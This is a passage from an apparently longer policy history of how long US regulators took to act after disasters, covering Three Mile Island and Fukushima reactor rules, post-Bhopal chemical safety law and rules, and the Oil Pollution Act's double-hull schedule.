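GAO's more basic concern was that Congress had no complete account of what had happened to the 176 items. It recommended that the NRC's chairman provide one. The chairman sent it on January 23, 1987, a year and a half after the audit and nearly eight years after the accident.

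### Two items from start to finish

Control rooms are an example of how the delays added up. Within minutes of the first failure at Three Mile Island, more than a hundred alarms went off, and the gauge that could have revealed the leaking valve was on the back of a panel. Item I.D.1 of the Action Plan therefore called for every utility to review its control room using human factors engineering, the study of how to design equipment that people can operate without mistakes.

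In the October 1980 letter Eisenhut said only that the NRC would require these reviews "in the coming months". In the meantime he advised utilities that were installing other new instruments to consider moving less important displays out of the way, which might save them from rebuilding the same panels later. The staff published guidelines in September 1981. The full requirements came in December 1982, when Eisenhut sent out his *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements. Requirements for emergency response capability*, a supplement to the 1980 document. The NRC's publication list, *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements (NUREG-0737)* (1980), dates the published version to January 1983.

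A utility now had to assemble a team of specialists, work out what operators would need to do in an emergency, and compare this with the controls and displays they had. It then had to report any problems and propose corrections for the staff to review. The supplement also covered computer displays of a plant's most important safety readings and instruments for monitoring an accident. The staff wanted utilities to plan all of this together, which was sensible because separate projects could have left operators with a control room that kept changing. But this meant giving up a common deadline, and the NRC negotiated a schedule with each plant. It made many of these schedules binding by order in 1984, five years after the accident. The physical changes came later still, often during refueling shutdowns, when crews could work on the panels with the reactor off.

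The fitness-for-duty rule has a clearer end date. The Action Plan included an item on operators' fitness to work, and in August 1982 the NRC proposed to require programs to keep people under the influence of alcohol or drugs out of sensitive areas. The industry offered to run its own programs. In 1986 the commissioners accepted the offer, postponed the rule and issued a nonbinding policy statement. In 1988 they proposed a stronger rule that included random drug testing. The NRC published the final rule on June 7, 1989, and plants had to comply by January 3, 1990. The final rule came a little over ten years after the accident, but for almost three of those years the NRC had deliberately held off to give voluntary programs a chance.

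### The backfit rule

Utilities complained throughout this period that the NRC kept changing its requirements for plants they had already built. Changes that a regulator requires in a nuclear plant already licensed or built are called backfits. A rule on backfits had existed since 1970, but the agency seldom applied it strictly, and in September 1985 it adopted a much tougher one.

Before imposing a backfit, the staff now had to show in a written analysis that the change would substantially increase safety and that this increase justified the cost. The rule covered new positions taken by the staff as well as new regulations, so the agency would have to justify each item in any further letter like that of October 1980. The rule exempted changes needed to make a plant comply with existing requirements or to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum level of safety that the Atomic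 Energy Act requires.

The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because it could be read as allowing the NRC to consider cost even when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC removed that ambiguity and reissued the rule in 1988, and the court upheld it in 1989.

The rule came too late to explain the delays in the Action Plan that GAO had measured, but it affected later NRC requirements. Requiring an analysis makes it harder to impose a long list of changes because of one accident, which helps if some of them are worthless. But the staff must then estimate the value of preventing accidents that have rarely or never happened, and a low estimate can stop a useful change.

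### The response to Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC set up a small task force of senior staff, which made 12 main recommendations in July. On March 12, 2012, a year and a day after the disaster, the agency issued three orders to American plants. One required every plant to have portable equipment and plans for keeping its fuel cool through a long loss of power. Another required every plant to have reliable instruments for measuring the water level in its spent fuel pools. The third required boiling water reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima to have stronger vents for releasing pressure.

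The commissioners declared the portable equipment and the vents necessary for adequate protection, so the backfit rule did not require a comparison of costs and benefits. They exempted the pool instruments from the rule. The 1985 rule thus did little to slow these orders, although it gave the agency a reason to keep the list of requirements short.

The NRC issued binding orders in 2012, 12 months after the disaster, and gave plants until the end of 2016 at the latest to finish the work on portable equipment and pool instruments. In 2013 it replaced the order on vents with a stricter one, whose last stage was due in June 2019. The closest equivalent after Three Mile Island, the set of orders of July 1981, took 27 months and mostly confirmed dates that had already passed. The NRC had no reason in 2012 to repeat the shutdowns of May 1979, since the disaster had happened abroad and its immediate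 cause was a tsunami that few American plants could face.

A permanent rule took much longer. The staff proposed one in November 2015 and sent the commissioners a final draft in December 2016. The commissioners did not vote until January 2019, when they split three to two. The majority removed a provision that would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake risks, leaving the NRC to deal with those risks plant by plant. The two dissenters argued that the change dropped one of the main lessons of Fukushima. The NRC published the rule on August 9, 2019, almost eight and a half years after the disaster. Because the NRC had issued orders first, plants had already completed most of the work the rule required.

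## Bhopal and the US chemical process safety rules

The NRC could order changes at reactors because it licensed them. Chemical plants had no comparable federal license, so after the gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984, Congress, OSHA and the EPA had to create most of the new requirements from scratch. Within two years, Congress required companies to disclose their hazardous chemicals. OSHA took more than seven years to require programs for preventing large releases, and the EPA's version did not fully bind existing plants until 1999.

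### The releases at Bhopal and Institute

On the night of December 2, 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides. EPA's *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years* reports 3,800 deaths and tens of thousands of injuries. Estimates that include later deaths are much higher.

OSHA immediately began investigating American producers and users of the same chemical. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the agency found that its standards dealt mainly with routine exposure and with emergencies such as spills, and did not specifically cover the hazards of chemical processes. For many other dangers, inspectors had to rely on employers' general duty of safety.

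On August 11, 1985, Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, released a cloud of aldicarb oxime and methylene chloride. Nobody died, but OSHA counted 135 people injured. The plant also made methyl isocyanate, so it was hard to argue that a disaster like Bhopal could happen only abroad. OSHA proposed fines of $32,100 and later agreed to accept $4,400 if the company bought an accident simulator to train its workers. The penalty did not require other companies to change their plants.

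### The right-to-know act

In June 1985, two months before the Institute release, the EPA started a voluntary program to make communities aware of chemical hazards and help them plan for accidents. Congress turned both aims into law with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), enacted on October 17, 1986, 22 months after Bhopal and 14 months after Institute. EPA's *25 Years of EPCRA* credits both releases with bringing about the law.

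As with the drug amendments of 1962, Congress had a bill to build on. It passed the right-to-know act as part of a law renewing Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous waste.

The act required each state to set up an emergency response commission, which then had to appoint local planning committees. Each committee had to include elected officials, emergency services, hospitals, companies and community groups, and its main job was to write a plan for a chemical accident. Companies had to report certain releases to the authorities and provide information about the hazardous chemicals they kept on site. Manufacturers also had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they had released or otherwise disposed of, and these figures went into a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

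The first of these annual reports were due in July 1988, three years and seven months after Bhopal. More than 19,000 manufacturing plants sent in over 74,000 reports, and the EPA published a national summary in June 1989. The agency did not extend the inventory to power plants, metal and coal mines and several other industries until 1997.

A company could comply with these requirements without changing how it ran its plant. That helps explain why they came so quickly, since companies can report which chemicals they store before anyone has decided how those chemicals should be stored. The EPA argues that the inventory gave companies a strong incentive to pollute less. But annual totals are a poor guide to the risk of a sudden disaster, because a plant with low emissions can still have a badly maintained tank.

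### OSHA's process safety standard

After Institute, OSHA carried out special inspections in a small part of the chemical industry and concluded that inspectors had to examine how a company managed its plant as well as the condition of its equipment. The program's final report warned that rules prescribing particular equipment would "freeze technology", and recommended standards for the overall management of chemical production. OSHA then issued a series of directives to its inspectors and extended the inspections to other industries that handled dangerous chemicals, but it did not propose a binding standard until July 17, 1990.

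In the meantime, Delaware, California and New Jersey had passed their own accident prevention laws. Chemical engineers set up a center in 1985 to publish guidance on process safety, and the American Petroleum Institute issued a recommended practice in 1990. Many plants were already following much of what OSHA proposed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules*, but the new standard would make these practices compulsory.

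Two explosions near Houston increased the pressure on OSHA. In October 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 complex in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people and injured 132, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals (§1926.64)* (1996). On July 5, 1990, an explosion at ARCO's plant in nearby Channelview killed 17. OSHA published its proposed process safety rule 12 days later.

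OSHA held hearings in Washington and, at a union's request, in Houston. It received more than 175 comments and almost 4,000 pages of testimony, and in September 1991 it reopened the record for comments on a study of contract workers. It published the final Process Safety Management standard on February 24, 1992, 19 months after the proposal. That was quick for OSHA, whose significant standards took nearly eight years on average, although the agency had been studying the problem since Bhopal.

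The standard requires a company to collect written information about its chemicals and equipment and to carry out a process hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong and how to prevent it. The company must write operating procedures, train its workers, inspect and maintain critical equipment, and give contractors the information they need to work safely. It must review the effects on safety before changing a chemical, a piece of equipment or a procedure. It must also investigate serious accidents and near misses. OSHA let companies choose many technical solutions themselves, as its inspection report had recommended.

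The standard took effect on May 26, 1992, but OSHA postponed the paragraphs on operating procedures, contractors, equipment maintenance and changes to a process. It phased in the hazard analyses over five years. According to EHSO, a website on workplace safety compliance, a company had to finish a quarter of its analyses by May 1994, half by May 1995, three quarters by May 1996 and the rest by May 26, 1997. Full compliance was therefore due about twelve and a half years after Bhopal. The schedule gave companies time to assemble qualified teams, but it also let some processes run for five years under the new standard before anyone analyzed their hazards.

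### The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990

The Clean Air Act Amendments became law on November 15, 1990, almost six years after Bhopal, while OSHA was still taking comments on its own proposed rule. *Section 304 of the Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990) gave the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, 12 months to issue a chemical process safety standard and listed 14 elements the standard had to include. OSHA missed the deadline by a little over three months.

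OSHA had published its proposal four months before Congress set this deadline, and the proposal covered many of the same elements as the statute. The statute therefore mattered less for starting the work than for requiring OSHA to finish it. The agency could no longer abandon the proposal or leave it unfinished for years, as agencies often do.

The same law gave the EPA three years to write rules protecting the public outside the plant fence. The EPA published its proposal on October 20, 1993, less than a month before the deadline, and issued the final rule more than two and a half years after the deadline.

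The Senate committee that worked on the bill had wanted to avoid deadlines of this kind. The Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History* explains that deadlines work well when people understand a problem and agree on the solution, and that deadlines let citizens sue an agency that fails to act. But the committee thought detailed instructions might be counterproductive at such an early stage. It also doubted that the EPA would use an entirely discretionary power to prevent accidents.

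The committee's solution was the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, usually called the Chemical Safety Board. Like the NTSB, its model, the Board would investigate accidents and recommend rules. The EPA would have 180 days to respond publicly to each recommendation. The committee wanted the Board to be independent because an agency that both writes rules and investigates accidents may be reluctant to admit that its rules were inadequate.

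Congress authorized the Board in the 1990 law, but according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, nobody funded it or appointed its members until 1998. It began work on January 5 of that year (CSB, 2023). By then both agencies had published the prevention rules that the Board was supposed to prompt. If Congress had relied on the Board alone, as the Senate committee proposed, the EPA might have had little pressure to write a rule before the end of the decade.

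### The EPA's Risk Management Program

The EPA started later than OSHA and had a wider task. It first had to decide which chemicals to cover and in what quantities, and it published that list on January 31, 1994. The prevention rule would apply to water treatment plants, cold storage warehouses and propane dealers as well as chemical factories and refineries.

The EPA's 1993 proposal drew about 770 written comments. In March 1995 the agency published a supplemental notice with new options, including requirements that varied with a site's level of risk, and received more than 280 further comments. It published the final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, on June 20, 1996, eleven and a half years after Bhopal.

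The rule divides industrial processes into three groups. The strictest, Program 3, covers processes in industries with a history of accidental releases and most processes that OSHA's standard covers. The EPA gave this group the same prevention requirements as that standard. A process can qualify for the least strict group, Program 1, if it has had no release with offsite consequences in the previous five years and no member of the public would be within range of its worst-case accident. All other processes fall into Program 2, which requires a simpler prevention program than Program 3.

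All covered sites had to estimate how far a worst-case release could spread and submit a risk management plan. The EPA intended these plans to be public, on the same reasoning as the right-to-know act, and hoped residents and local officials would use them to press companies for improvements.

Existing sites had until June 21, 1999 to comply. That year, Congress limited public access to the worst-case information. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a legal history of the program, attributes this law to concerns about the disclosure requirements. The law kept the plans in place but weakened one of the main ways the EPA expected them to prevent accidents.

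The second round of comments probably improved the rule. A single standard would have been either too weak for a large refinery or too expensive for a small propane dealer, and the 1995 notice gave the EPA a way to treat them differently. The extra round also helps explain why the EPA missed its deadline by so much.

### Did Bhopal or the later explosions cause the prevention rules?

The measured lag depends heavily on which disaster is treated as the trigger. The table gives the lag in completed years and months from both the Bhopal disaster (December 3, 1984) and the Phillips explosion (October 23, 1989).

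| Step | Date | Since Bhopal | Since Phillips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-know act | October 17, 1986 | 1 year 10 months | Before Phillips |
| Clean Air Act Amendments | November 15, 1990 | 5 years 11 months | 1 year |
| OSHA standard published | February 24, 1992 | 7 years 2 months | 2 years 4 months |
| EPA rule published | June 20, 1996 | 11 years 6 months | 6 years 7 months |
| Last OSHA hazard analyses due | May 26, 1997 | 12 years 5 months | 7 years 7 months |
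| Chemical Safety Board opens | January 5, 1998 | 13 years 1 month | 8 years 2 months |
| Existing sites must comply with EPA rule | June 21, 1999 | 14 years 6 months | 9 years 7 months |

At the time, one Oil & Gas Journal report said OSHA began tightening process safety because of Phillips. Another, *Proposed OSHA Safety Regs Target Process Plant Procedures*, also attributed the change to Bhopal, a 1984 gas explosion in Mexico City, the ARCO explosion and a hydrogen fluoride release at Texas City.

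The first report was wrong about when the work began. OSHA had been investigating the problem since Bhopal and inspecting plants under its special program since Institute. But the report may have been right about why OSHA decided to write a rule, because the agency had gone almost five years without proposing one and then did so within nine months of Phillips. OSHA could hardly have drafted such a detailed proposal so quickly without its earlier work.

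The Phillips explosion also influenced the standard's content. A contractor had been working near the release, so OSHA commissioned the study of contract labor that later led it to reopen the record. The ARCO explosion came too late to affect the proposal much, but it kept the issue in the news as the hearings and the final votes in Congress approached.

There is better evidence that Congress was already working on prevention before Phillips. The Senate's history quotes a February 18, 1988 letter in which the chairman of the NTSB discussed how his agency would work with the planned Chemical Safety Board. Somebody in Congress had therefore been developing this part of the law for at least 20 months by the time of Phillips. Other accidents, such as the 1988 explosion at the PEPCON plant in Nevada, which killed two people and injured 350, had kept attention on the subject.

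Bhopal is therefore the better starting point because it led OSHA to discover the gap in its standards, although Phillips probably got OSHA to close it. Counting from Phillips would leave out the five years in which OSHA knew about the gap but had not proposed a rule, making the government look much quicker than it was. The 40 deaths at Phillips and ARCO happened during the longer lag. Nobody can show that an earlier rule would have prevented them, but it would have required both companies to look for such hazards.

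The European Economic Community had acted sooner, adopting its Seveso Directive on major industrial accidents in 1982 after disasters in the 1970s at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy. American regulators thus had an example of a prevention law before Bhopal, and OSHA cited the directive in 1992.

### West Fertilizer and the fight over the 2017 rule

The most recent attempt to strengthen the EPA's rule began with a disaster in West, Texas. On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer storage and distribution site there caused ammonium nitrate to explode, killing 15 people, including some of the firefighters, and injuring more than 250.

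President Obama responded 106 days later, on August 1, with an executive order directing the EPA, OSHA and other agencies to improve chemical safety. The order did not bind any company. In June 2015 the agencies published nonbinding advice on storing ammonium nitrate.

The EPA published its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* on January 13, 2017, almost three years and nine months after the explosion. Some manufacturers would have to consider safer technologies, such as using a less dangerous chemical, and companies would in some circumstances need outside auditors instead of auditing themselves. The amendments also called for more coordination with local emergency services and easier public access to information about chemical hazards. But the EPA did not add ammonium nitrate to its list of regulated substances. Much of the new rule, like the effectiveness requirement after thalidomide,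 dealt with something other than the immediate cause of the disaster.

President Trump took office a week later, before the amendments had taken effect, and in June 2017 the EPA postponed them. Several states asked a federal appeals court to overturn the delay (State Petitioners, 2017), and the court did so in August 2018. But companies had until 2021 or 2022 to meet most of the new requirements, and in December 2019 the EPA repealed several of the main ones, including the safer-technology studies and outside audits. Mondaq notes that a duty to coordinate with local emergency services had already taken effect in 2018.

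Under President Biden, the EPA restored and expanded many of the repealed requirements in a rule published on March 11, 2024. The rule gave companies until May 10, 2027 to comply with most of them and until May 10, 2028 to update their risk management plans. The EPA rejected a petition to reconsider the rule in December 2024. In March 2025, under President Trump, the agency announced that it would reconsider the rule.

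EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on February 24, would undo much of the 2024 rule. Only newly covered Program 3 processes would need a study of safer technologies, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. The EPA would either drop the requirement for outside audits or limit it to sites with at least two reportable accidents in five years and end it after ten years. The proposal would also remove the duty to give the public information on request, which the EPA considers a security risk.

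The EPA's main evidence is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 rule existed. The agency also expects companies to save about $235 million to $242 million a year, according to the Office of Management and Budget. The fall in accidents reasonably suggests that the older program was working, but it does not show how many of the remaining accidents the additional requirements could prevent, since no plant has yet had to comply with most of them.

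Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment (2026) and other opponents filed comments in May, after the EPA extended the comment period. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule later in the year. Until the EPA issues one, the 2024 rule and its deadlines stand. If the agency keeps the safer-technology and audit requirements, they will first bind companies 14 years after the explosion at West.

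The repeated reversals also give companies a reason to wait. A company that prepared early for the 2017 audits may have spent money on a requirement that the EPA repealed before the compliance date. A company preparing now for May 2027 faces the same risk.

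## Exxon Valdez, the Oil Pollution Act and double hulls

After Bhopal, Congress let agencies decide how companies should prevent accidents, but after the Exxon Valdez oil spill it made the central technical decision itself. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required oil tankers in American waters to have double hulls and set dates by which older ships had to comply or leave. Agencies could not miss or repeal those deadlines, but the last one was January 1, 2015, almost 26 years after the spill.

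The Exxon Valdez struck Bligh Reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound on March 24, 1989, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act 512 days later, on August 18, 1990.

### A bill stalled since 1975

Congressional committees had been considering oil spill liability bills since 1975, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for U.S* (1990). The existing law usually capped a tanker owner's liability for a federal cleanup at $150 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's internal volume (Edelman, *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, 1990). Disagreement over whether a new law should override stricter state laws was a major obstacle to passing one. In 1983 GAO called the role of the coastal states the principal unresolved issue. The same dispute kept the United States out of two international agreements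 that would have given spill victims access to an international fund but overridden state liability limits for seagoing tankers.

Congress still took months to settle on a bill after the Exxon Valdez spill, although a journal article also titled *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* says the stalemate "seemed to disappear overnight". The House passed its bill on November 9, 1989, and the Senate passed a revised version ten days later, but negotiators from the two chambers did not reach an agreement until July 26, 1990, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990). They had to decide whether to join the international agreements, what to require of ships' hulls, whether the owners of the oil should share the shipowner's liability, and what states and companies should each do in a cleanup.

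Further spills kept pressure on Congress to pass the bill. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous final votes partly to three other spills within a single 24-hour period. Edelman describes several more from 1990. Ships and barges spilled more than a million gallons in the approaches to Port Newark. In June the supertanker Mega Borg exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and lost more than four million gallons, much of which burned. In July a tanker hit a group of barges near Galveston, spilling about 500,000 gallons. These accidents probably made it harder for the negotiators to let the bill die, but both chambers had already passed a version by November 1989, so the 1990 spills can explain only the last stage of its passage.

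The compromise favored the states, which kept the right to impose stricter liability. When Bush signed the law, he said he regretted that the negotiators had rejected the international agreements. The oil industry won one important concession, that the owners of a ship's cargo would not be jointly liable for a spill. But the American Petroleum Institute, its trade association, warned that companies could now face unlimited liability in individual states.

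The bill may have predated the disaster. A blog post, *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Signed into Law 30 Years Ago* (2020), dates the bill's introduction to March 16, 1989, eight days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Congress was finishing work it had begun long before, as with the drug amendments of 1962.

### What took effect first

The new liability rules applied to any spill after August 18, 1990. They raised a shipowner's limit to $1,200 per gross ton, which increased the maximum liability for a 50,000-ton tanker from $7.5 million to $60 million. There was no limit if the spill resulted from gross negligence, willful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety or operating standard. Congress also used an existing five-cent fee on each barrel of oil to build a $1 billion cleanup fund. The fund could pay victims when the owner had reached the liability limit or nobody knew who had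 caused the spill.

Companies' response planning was slower, although the law required it. The Coast Guard did not approve the first company's plan until February 4, 1994, according to Maritime Reporter (1994), and ships did not have to carry equipment for removing spilled oil until that June.

Bush worried that the new liability would drive large companies out of the business and leave it to smaller ones that could not afford a cleanup. In his signing statement, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), he promised to watch for this. Some major oil companies did leave, largely to avoid liability, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), an expert committee's assessment that Congress had requested in the act. The committee did not establish whether the independent owners who replaced them were less able to pay for a cleanup.

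### Double hulls

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between its oil and the sea, while a double-hull tanker has two, usually about two meters apart, according to *Limitations of Double-Hull Tankers* by the campaign group Living Oceans. The space between the layers holds seawater as ballast when the ship sails without cargo and is empty when it is loaded. A rock or another ship has to break through both layers before any oil escapes. Some older tankers had only a double bottom, which helps in a grounding, or only double sides, which help in a collision.

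Congress chose the double hull before it had the results of a full comparison with other designs. The act gave the Secretary of Transportation six months to determine whether other designs or operating methods would protect the sea as well as double hulls. A National Research Council study compared 17 designs and found that none was best in every kind of accident, Oil & Gas Journal reported in March 1991. According to the study, the double hull would not prevent every spill but was among the best values for money, which made Congress's choice defensible.

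### The phase-out schedule

Under the act, new tankers needed a double hull to operate in American waters if they were ordered after June 30, 1990, or delivered after January 1, 1994. The first date was seven weeks before Bush signed the law, so owners could not avoid the requirement by rushing to order single-hull ships once it passed.

For older ships, the deadline depended on size, age and type of hull. The table gives the age at which a ship had to stop operating in American waters. The rules are in section 3703a of title 46 of the U.S. Code, and the full original schedule is in the National Research Council's copy of the 1990 text.

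| Size in gross tons | Hull | Age limit from 1995 | From 2000 | From 2005 | Final day at any age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000–14,999 | Single | 40 | 35 | 25 | January 1, 2010 |
| 5,000–14,999 | Double bottom or double sides | 45 | 40 | 30 | January 1, 2015 |
| 15,000–29,999 | Single | 40 | 30 | 25 | January 1, 2010 |
| 15,000–29,999 | Double bottom or double sides | 45 | 35 | 30 | January 1, 2015 |
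| 30,000 or more | Single | 28 | 23 | 23 | January 1, 2010 |
| 30,000 or more | Double bottom or double sides | 33 | 28 | 28 | January 1, 2015 |

The age limits mostly fell a year or two at a time, but the smallest class's limit for single hulls stayed at 35 years until the beginning of 2005 and then dropped to 25. Vessels under 5,000 tons had until January 1, 2015 to get a double hull or an approved equivalent.

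Under the schedule, the Exxon Valdez, a single-hull ship of 110,831 gross tons, had an age limit of 23 from 2000. Its age counted from delivery, which Shigenaka, of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), dates to December 11, 1986. Its last legal day would therefore have been December 10, 2009, about three weeks before the general ban on single hulls. A sister ship delivered in 1987, the S/R Long Beach, would not turn 23 until after the general ban took effect, so its last legal day was January 1, 2010. By then it was the only single-hull tanker left in the Alaska trade, according to Petroleum News.

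The Oil Pollution Act kept the Exxon Valdez out of Prince William Sound by excluding any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons since March 22, 1989. Scientific American's *Exxon Valdez Laid to Rest* says that a different section of the act, the ban on single hulls, forced the ship into exile in Europe after the spill. The ban's schedule does not support this, since the ship could have used most American ports for almost two more decades.

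Adding a double bottom or double sides would have given a single-hull ship five more years before its phase-out deadline, but the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Phase-out Requirements for Single Hull Tank Vessels* (2000) confirmed that such conversions did not change the deadline if made after August 18, 1990. In 1997 Congress also blocked most attempts to gain time by having a ship remeasured into a smaller class, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping*.

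Congress wrote the largest loophole into the law itself. Until 2015, a tanker without a double hull could still unload at a licensed deepwater port, or transfer its oil to other ships in designated zones more than 60 miles offshore. International rules at the time allowed an old tanker to sail until it was 30 if it carried less oil in some tanks, so that if the hull was pierced, seawater would flow in before oil flowed out. The National Research Council concluded that the two provisions together had "virtually nullified" the American age limit for the largest single-hull tankers.

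Even without the loophole, the age limits would have removed few tankers carrying imported oil in the early years, because hardly any ships over 25 years old were trading to the United States before the act. Many owners would have scrapped their ships before the deadline anyway. The law was harder on owners of ships that carried oil between American ports. Those ships had to be built in the United States and cost much more to replace, and their owners generally expected to retire them with years of useful life left.

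### The interim rules

Congress expected the Coast Guard to reduce the risk from single-hull ships during the long wait for double hulls, and gave it 12 months to issue a final rule requiring whatever structural and operating changes were feasible. According to the Coast Guard's *Operational Measures To Reduce Oil Spills From Existing Tank Vessels* (1996), the agency did not publish its first request for information until November 1, 1991, more than ten weeks after the final rule was due. It proposed a rule in October 1993, held a public meeting the following January, and then divided the work into three parts.

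The first part, published in August 1994, dealt with emergency equipment for transferring oil from a damaged ship, which might limit a spill but would not prevent an accident. The second was published on July 30, 1996, nearly five years late and more than seven years after the Exxon Valdez spill. It required owners to give officers written guidance on working together on the bridge, have ships surveyed more thoroughly, test how they maneuvered, and calculate the depth of water under the keel before entering or leaving port. Most of it took effect that November.

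In January 1997 the Coast Guard finished the third part, on structural changes, and required none because it had decided that no change to existing single-hull ships was both technically and economically feasible. The National Research Council did not check this conclusion. International rules already required some older tankers to set aside protective spaces or carry their oil differently, so some changes were technically possible, though the Coast Guard may have been right about the cost.

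One commenter accused the Coast Guard of delaying on purpose and of proposing little more than minor adjustments to what the industry already did. The agency replied that dividing the rule had given the public more chances to comment. It also said it was making some voluntary international guidance compulsory and adding requirements where international rules had none. It did not explain in detail why it had missed the deadline. Considering hundreds of comments on difficult engineering questions took some of the time, but officials did not publish even a request for data until the deadline had passed.

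### Spill volumes and hull performance

Large spills became less frequent soon after the act passed. The National Research Council counted 18 spills of more than a million gallons in American waters between 1973 and 1990, about one a year, and none from 1991 to 1995. If such spills had continued at random at the earlier rate, the chance of five years without one would have been less than 1 percent, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the total volume spilled depended so heavily on a few large accidents that one or two more could have changed the trend.

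Double hulls cannot explain the improvement either. The first compulsory retirements came in 1995, and double-hull ships made up only 10 percent of the world's tanker fleet in 1994, up from 4 percent in 1990. The committee credited several other changes, including stricter inspections by ports, better checks by companies that hired tankers, and the act's liability provisions. It had no good way to separate these effects, partly because the Coast Guard had changed its method of recording spills three times. But the liability provisions applied early enough to have contributed, and they gave owners a reason to be more careful with the ships they already had.

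The committee estimated the effect of double hulls by comparing 36 tankers and barges in simulated collisions and groundings. It projected that replacing a single-hull fleet with double-hull vessels would eliminate four out of five spills from these accidents and two thirds of the oil they released. Collisions and groundings had caused about 70 percent of the oil spilled from tankers and barges over the previous 15 years, which implies that total spillage would fall by a little under half. The committee put the extra cost of building and running a double-hull world fleet for 20 years at about $30 billion, or roughly ten cents a barrel.

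The results varied greatly with the design. Some new double-hull tankers had cargo tanks that ran the full width of the ship, so one hole could empty a very large tank. On average, these ships would lose about twice as much oil as double-hull ships with divided tanks, and in the worst accidents they would perform worse than single-hull ships. Four of the 19 double-hull designs could also become unstable during loading or unloading. All of them met the international design rules of the time, which regulators had written for single hulls. The double-hull requirement was therefore enforceable before anyone had settled how to design double hulls well.

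The 1998 committee ruled out double hulls as the cause of the fall in spills it measured, and its evidence that they would help came from simulations. The online summary of *Environmental Performance of Tanker Designs in Collision and Grounding*, a later Transportation Research Board study, overstates these results by saying the committee had found double hulls effective in reducing spills.

Later accidents provided some evidence that double hulls work. In 2009 the double-hull tanker SKS Satilla hit a submerged oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which tore a large gash in its side, but it spilled no oil, according to NOAA's *A Final Farewell to Oil Tankers with Single Hulls* (2014). In October 2010 Congress nevertheless required at least two vessels to escort double-hull tankers in Prince William Sound, extending a rule that had applied only to single-hull ships.

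### The Erika and the Prestige

In November 1990, the United States proposed an international double-hull requirement to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. The resulting rules took effect in July 1993. They phased out single-hull tankers more slowly than the American schedule did. An existing tanker could generally trade until it was 30 years old, and the last single-hull ships could have stayed in service until about 2023.

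Two disasters in Europe brought that date forward. The tanker Erika broke apart off Brittany in December 1999, and the Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002. Both were old single-hull ships carrying heavy fuel oil.

| Disaster | IMO adopts new schedule | In force | End date for most single-hull tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | March 1992 | July 1993 | About 2023 |
| Erika, December 1999 | April 2001 | September 2002 | 2015 |
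| Prestige, November 2002 | December 2003 | April 2005 | 2010 |

The IMO adopted its first schedule for phasing out single-hull tankers three years after the Exxon Valdez spill. It revised the schedule about 16 months after the Erika spill and again just over 12 months after the Prestige spill. The last revision banned most single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil as soon as it took effect. Governments could still allow some single-hull tankers to carry other oil after 2010.

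The revisions were easier than the original rule. Governments had already agreed on what a double hull was and which ships needed one, so they argued mainly about dates. More double-hull ships were available to replace the old ones. The IMO also risked losing control of the rules if it waited. The Senate Commerce Committee heard that Spain and France had acted on their own against single-hull tankers after the Prestige, and that the European Commission had adopted a faster schedule. European Union rules took effect in October 2003, 11 months after the sinking and before the IMO had finished its revision.

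The Prestige spill did not change the American double-hull schedule. In February 2003 Representative Lois Capps of California introduced a bill to move the deadline up to 2007, according to Marine Link's *Single-Hull Phase-Out Bill Introduced* (2003), but Congress did not pass it. The case for urgency was weaker in the United States because the damage had happened abroad and the American schedule was already stricter. At 26, the Prestige was too old to enter an ordinary American port, although the smaller and slightly younger Erika could still have entered one when it broke up. A repeat disaster can evidently take years off a schedule already in law, but the Erika and Prestige spills did so in a system whose deadlines were later than the American ones.

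The United States declined to commit to the accelerated international rules. Some American tankers followed them anyway because they called at foreign ports that enforced them, and in 2005 the Coast Guard issued guidance on how their owners could document compliance (Marine Link, *Single-Hull Phase Out Guidelines Accelerated*, 2005).

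## The 2008 financial crisis and the Dodd–Frank Act

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress left most technical decisions to regulators, whereas it had written the double-hull deadlines into the Oil Pollution Act itself. President Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act on July 21, 2010, 674 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The act called for about 390 rules, and five years later agencies had finished fewer than two thirds of them.

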